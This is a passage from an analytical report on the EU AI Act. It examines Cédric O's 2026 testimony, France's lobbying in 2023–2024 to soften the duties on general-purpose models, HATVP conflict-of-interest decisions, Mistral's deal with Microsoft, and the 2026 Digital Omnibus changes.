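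The duties are much heavier for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but few companies that train such models are small. The European Commission estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. O answered that powerful models will probably become easier and easier to train. If they do, and the EU doesn't change the threshold, the heavier duties will gradually apply to smaller companies. This is a good reason to revise the threshold regularly, which the drafters expected to happen anyway.

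The estimate also leaves out the delay and legal uncertainty that O complained about. Mensch gave some idea of the wider burden when he told the inquiry that Mistral had a five-person compliance team. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he described this as doable, if tiresome, for a company of 1,000 employees, but frightening for someone about to start one. He argued that regulation favours large companies because only they can absorb the extra cost. However, Mistral's team handles data protection and copyright law as well as the AI Act, so we can't attribute its cost to the rules on models.

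### Could Mistral have started after the Act?

Chatelain said she was delighted that the Act had not stopped Mistral from growing. O replied that Mistral was older than the Act, and that it was a very good question whether anyone could have founded it afterwards. By the time the law arrived, he said, the company had raised several hundred million euros and was no longer a start-up.

He is right that Mistral's success is weak evidence of how the rules affect newcomers, because the company started before they applied. But the duties would hardly have stopped it. A new company releasing a small open model like Mistral 7B under today's law would mainly need a copyright policy and a summary of its training content.

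The Act could still discourage founders or investors who believe that Europe is hostile to AI, as Mensch thinks it does, but the evidence for this is thin. Chatelain said the inquiry had looked for macroeconomic studies of how regulation, particularly the EU's data protection law, affects companies, and that no witness had been able to supply one. O had none either. But earlier in the hearing he had marvelled that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had just raised €1 billion within weeks for a new start-up, on the strength of "a simple idea". LeCun is too famous to be a typical founder, but investors were evidently still willing to back an ambitious AI company in Europe after the Act came into force.

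### Authorisation and dates

O mistakenly told the inquiry that above a certain level of training power "you have to apply for an authorisation". The company only has to notify the Commission, and it does not need permission to train or release the model. A licensing system would let the Commission hold up every release, so O's description makes the law sound considerably more restrictive than it is.

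He was also imprecise about where the rules came from. He said the European Commission woke up after Elon Musk's letter on the risks of AI, presumably the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter may well have influenced the debate, but it was Parliament that wrote duties on foundation models into its version of the bill.

O said that the provisions he objected to entered the text in September 2023. That date fits only the later tier for the most powerful models, because he had already attacked Parliament's article on foundation models in June. That article, which The Future Society reprints, contained no compute threshold, but it covered models offered on their own or embedded in a product, including those under open-source licences.

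The mistake barely weakens his argument. Chatelain had suggested that O's position changed between his time in government and at Mistral, and O replied that the disputed rules did not exist when he was a minister. That is true whether the rules date from June or September 2023, since he left office in May 2022.

### Whether his views changed

O then told Chatelain that his positions had not changed "one iota", and offered to send her quotations. Corporate Europe Observatory says his opinions as a minister were "completely different". It cites his remark at a technology conference in New York in 2022: "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He was calling for a European framework for AI, and added that he would accept different rules in the EU and the United States if necessary.

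Both can be right about the facts. In 2022 the AI bill mainly regulated uses, and O was also working on the two online platform laws, in which the PRAIRIE Institute credits him with a key role. He could want more regulation of that kind and still oppose duties on models, which became the central dispute only after ChatGPT. His 2026 testimony supports this reading, because he still praised the platform laws and wanted stricter rules for AI products aimed at children. He had also worried about the competitiveness of European companies as a minister, so that concern predates Mistral.

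"Not one iota" is nevertheless too strong. In 2022 he was prepared to let European and American rules diverge, but in his letter of June 2023 he asked for common binding rules. The two positions are compatible if he saw separate rules as a last resort, but the emphasis had clearly shifted. In the letter he also supported safety tests before release, which conflicts with his later claim that regulating the technology itself makes no sense.

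## French efforts to soften the rules after the agreement

On 11 December 2023, three days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron told an innovation event in Toulouse that the planned rules were "not a good idea". According to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023), he argued that Europe was already far behind the United States and China, that Britain would not have the same restrictions, and that the EU might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". He said Europe would have to look at the rules again if it lost leaders or pioneers because of them.

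Macron objected to regulating more than other countries do, an argument that would apply equally to strict rules on uses. This differed slightly from O's later argument to the inquiry, which opposed regulating models rather than uses. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, replied in the Financial Times that the Act would strengthen innovation and research and give companies legal certainty, according to ANSA (2024).

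### The dispute of January 2024

The December agreement still needed formal approval from the Council and Parliament, and officials had not finished the text. They spent January bringing the recitals into line with the articles, according to a note from the Council of the European Union (2024). Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but impose no duties. France tried to use this stage to win changes. A French official said France wanted to reopen the trilogue, according to a Politico report cited by Pinsent Masons.

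France particularly disliked the compute threshold, which it thought was too low, and the public summary of training content. COMMUNIA's *AI Act* (2024), citing Le Monde, reports that the government feared the summary would give away the business secrets of companies such as Mistral. A French source spoke of protecting these companies' manufacturing recipes. France wanted a third party to collect requests from rights holders and pass them to the developers, so that the information would not be public.

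COMMUNIA, which campaigns for wider public access to culture and knowledge, answered that the law required a list of ingredients, not a recipe. It added that an intermediary could not handle the requests in practice, because almost everyone who publishes online is a rights holder, and that researchers and the general public would have no access.

The fear for business secrets had some basis. The head of a consultancy that works with Mistral told L'Express, in an article reproduced by Econocom, that finding and organising good training data takes rare skill. A developer's choice of data may therefore be a business secret in itself. But the summary would not have been detailed enough to reveal it, because the draft recital asked only for the main data collections and a general description of the rest.

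### Why France did not block the law

Bertuzzi (2024) reports that France spent January trying to delay the ambassadors' vote and to find enough allies to win concessions or even reject the agreement. Belgium, which had just taken over the presidency of the Council, gave governments the choice of accepting the text without changes or rejecting it.

France could not block the law alone, because the Council passes this kind of law by qualified majority. Blocking it takes at least four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy, which had jointly proposed codes of conduct in November, together have about 47% and would have needed only one more country. Without Germany, France and Italy have about 28%, which is below the threshold.

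On 30 January, the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, who had been the main German opponent of the agreement, announced that Berlin would support it. His coalition partners had not shared his view. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important topic, so it decided to avoid a fight. The French government was divided too. Bertuzzi writes that the culture and interior ministries opposed the economy ministry's criticism: the culture ministry wanted to protect rights holders, and the interior ministry was happy with the exceptions for the police.

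The ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text on 2 February 2024. An unnamed EU diplomat said France, the last holdout, supported it subject to "strict conditions", Insurance Journal reported.

### What France obtained

According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, the French economy ministry said, "The French position has become favourable because we have been heard". The ministry claimed to have won regular updates of the compute threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), however, said that France had backed down on both the threshold and the summary.

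The documents mostly support Open Future. Neither the threshold nor the duty to publish a summary changed. In place of amendments, France got a one-page declaration, the European Commission's *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024), which made three promises:

- a group of national experts would help the Commission avoid duplicate procedures for products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery;
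- the AI Office would provide a template for the training summary that balanced trade secrets against the rights of copyright holders;
- when updating the criteria for general-purpose models, the Commission would take into account how quickly their performance was changing.

The last promise is weaker than the "regular update" that Agence Europe described, because it includes no timetable or commitment to raise the threshold. The threshold had not risen by July 2026.

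The sentence on trade secrets was included in the final law, in Recital 107. But the same wording was already in the draft that Pinsent Masons quoted while France was trying to reopen the talks, so it was not a last-minute concession in return for France's vote. France may have secured it earlier, during the technical work.

France also did not put its conditions on the official record at the time. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2024) lists statements by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission, but none by France.

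France also hoped to influence how the Commission applied the law. It said it would like to host all or part of the AI Office, and that it intended to be "very closely involved" in the Office's work wherever it was based. This was a sensible approach, because the Commission still had to adopt about 20 pieces of secondary legislation and planned to staff the Office partly with experts on loan from national governments. But the Commission's declaration contains no commitment to France on the Office.

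### The Senate's accusation

On 20 December 2023, while France was resisting the agreement, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the government that O had influenced France's position on the Act and tried to weaken the legislation. She said he had made himself the best advocate of the American technology giants. According to the official record of the French Senate (2023), she asked how a former minister who had joined a company with interests of its own could sit on a committee advising the state on AI. She also mentioned press reports of his "spectacular" enrichment.

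Barrot, who was still digital minister, replied that policing former ministers' conflicts of interest was a job for the HATVP, France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life. He rejected the claim that private interests had dictated the French position, saying that the government had listened to everyone concerned and been guided only by the general interest. This does not really contradict the claim that O had influence, since the government could have listened to him and found him convincing.

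Morin-Desailly answered that Barrot was defending the indefensible. She said O had not declared Mistral to the HATVP, which had stopped him from joining the IT company Atos. Senators from every group except the president's applauded her. But she produced no evidence of what O had said to the government, and Barrot did not describe the government's contacts with him.

### What the HATVP had restricted

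The HATVP reviews the paid jobs that ministers take in companies during the three years after they leave office. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) allowed O to set up his consultancy on several conditions:

- he could not work for, advise or invest in a company if, as a minister in the previous three years, he had supervised it or had a hand in its contracts with the state or in decisions about its operations;
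- he could not lobby or sell services to the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until 20 May 2025;
- he could not lobby ministers who had served alongside him, or former advisers from his own and related ministerial offices who still held public posts, until three years after they had stopped working together.

The HATVP advised O to be particularly cautious with digital companies and suggested that he consult it before taking one as a client or buying a stake in one. It did not forbid him to own shares in tech companies, although Corporate Europe Observatory says it did.

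The Atos decision followed from the first condition. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) explains that the French state had granted Atos subsidies for quantum computing, 5G and cloud projects in 2021, and that O's office had given opinions on them. Joining the board would have put him at substantial risk of committing a criminal offence. Mistral did not exist until almost a year after he left the government, so he could not have made any such decision about it. If Morin-Desailly was right that O had not declared Mistral, he may have ignored the authority's advice without breaking a rule, but this is less clear because the opinion also required him to return to the authority before starting any new professional activity.

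The limits on lobbying are more relevant to the AI Act. They covered the economy ministry, the main critic of the Act within the government, and its minister, Bruno Le Maire, under whom O had served. But they did not mention the EU institutions, and they seem not to have covered Macron, since the French president is not a member of the government. O could therefore have argued Mistral's case in Brussels, or to the president, without breaching the limits.

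In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). The outcome is unknown. The authority later approved two more of his projects that year, with similar limits on lobbying. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) let him join the board of Solocal, a digital services company, and its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) let him run a new education company in which he would own 49.5%. Neither opinion mentions Mistral.

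Some politicians thought the authority had been too lenient. At a later hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy raised the case of a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a well-known French AI company and lobbied the EU institutions for it. The deputy did not name the former minister, but the description fits O.

### The evidence of O's influence

O had access to Macron and a financial motive. Fortune (2023) described him as the head of Mistral's lobbying and a close ally of Macron. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, his shares in Mistral had reportedly earned him €23 million. It also reports that Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next. This is the most direct evidence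 that French start-ups influenced Macron, but Polu was describing his own experience, not O's.

France's January requests also closely matched Mistral's interests. Mensch publicly opposed having to disclose business secrets, and sources told Insurance Journal that Mistral was lobbying the government on the issue. O was still advising the company at the time. But the government wanted a national AI champion and so had its own reasons to make the same demands, and Barrot had called Parliament's version excessive back in June 2023. No published document or first-hand account shows O changing a French position. He probably helped strengthen a view the government already held, but there isn't enough evidence to say how much difference he made.

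### The Microsoft partnership

In late February 2024, weeks after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million in Mistral, which would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. The news was awkward because Mistral's supporters had defended lighter rules as a way to make Europe less dependent on American technology. Barrot had told the Senate in December that Europe was not condemned to be a vassal of the United States.

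Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the deal called the whole argument about European sovereignty into question. It quotes the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who said that many people involved in the Act had noticed Big Tech companies lobbying less towards the end of the negotiations, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft.

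Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while it was "lobbying fiercely" to soften the law, according to MLex's corrected report, *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The overlap does not show that Microsoft directed or paid for the lobbying, or that the French government knew about the talks. Mistral had reason to oppose duties on its own models even without a partner. Any role O may have had in the negotiations with Microsoft is undocumented.

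The government showed no embarrassment in public. In early March, the deputy Mireille Clapot asked about the partnership and Mistral's retreat from open source. Marina Ferrari, who had succeeded Barrot, called the deal good news for France and Europe. In the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* (2024), she said that Mistral had combined open and commercial models from the start, and that its plan to sell through many channels would make the market less concentrated.

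Microsoft's investment did little to change who owned Mistral. Two American investment firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, had already led a €385 million funding round in December, about 25 times what Microsoft put in. Mistral's reliance on Microsoft's servers was a more serious objection, but many European companies have the same problem. If Mistral was a poor guarantee of European independence, that was already clear before the Microsoft deal.

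### The rest of 2024

O stopped advising Mistral in February 2024, and his part in French policy on the Act is hard to trace after that. He and Mensch sat on the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, the committee Morin-Desailly had complained about. Former prime minister Élisabeth Borne had set it up, and it also included people from Google and Meta. But its report came out in March, after the ambassadors had approved the text, so it could affect only how France wanted the EU to apply the law.

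EU ministers gave the Act their final approval in May, again unanimously. This time France attached a statement, and its tone was very different from Macron's in Toulouse. In the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), France welcomed an "innovative text" that would give Europeans safe access to AI. It repeated the Commission's three promises from February and asked for nothing more.

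The argument then moved to the template for the public summary of training data, on which parts of the French state disagreed. The culture minister commissioned a report to propose a template that France could put forward at European level. The report, published in December 2024, presented the summary and the copyright policy as two means to greater transparency. In January of that year, the government had wanted to keep the summary out of public view.

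In its *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), issued in May, the French Senate's European affairs committee deplored the third draft's weaker transparency requirements and its demand for only "reasonable efforts" on some copyright risks. The committee also criticised the draft for relying on robots.txt, a file websites use to tell crawlers what not to collect, because crawlers can ignore it.

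On the template, the senators rejected a plan to let developers list only 10% of the websites they used. They wanted developers to list every web address and the date of collection, and denied that this would violate trade secrecy. They also opposed easier terms for small companies. These were the views of a parliamentary committee, not the government, but they show that by 2025 some French pressure on Brussels was for stricter rules.

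The final template was closer to what the economy ministry had wanted. Mondaq's *European Commission's AI Code of Practice and Training Data Summary Template* says it is designed to give enough detail without compromising trade secrets. A developer may reveal little in its summary. Mistral's summary for Ministral 3 3B, for example, names a single public dataset.

### The outcome in 2025 and 2026

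The Commission published the finished code of practice in July 2025, and Mistral signed it that summer. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Signing was voluntary, and Meta refused. Mistral's decision fits Mensch's view that the Act was workable.

The duties on models began to apply in August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026. In between, the EU loosened other parts of the Act. Negotiators agreed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 7 May 2026, six days before O testified. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), its main changes were these:

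| Part of the Act | Change |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive fields | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under EU safety law | Postponed to August 2028 |
| AI in industrial machinery | Moved from the Act's high-risk rules to the EU's machinery rules |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Postponed by four months, to December 2026 |
| Banned practices | Extended to systems that make sexualised deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
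| AI Office | Given a role in overseeing AI systems built on general-purpose models, and those embedded in very large platforms and search engines |

The machinery exemption resembles France's 2024 request that companies not have to follow two sets of procedures for one product. But industry across Europe had also been pressing for relief, so France was not solely responsible for the exemption.

The Omnibus kept the duties and the compute threshold for general-purpose models. If anything, it increased supervision, because the AI Office may now also look at products that Mistral builds on its own models. The delays mainly affected the rules on high-risk uses, which O would have kept on schedule, while the model rules that he and Mensch had opposed took effect on time.
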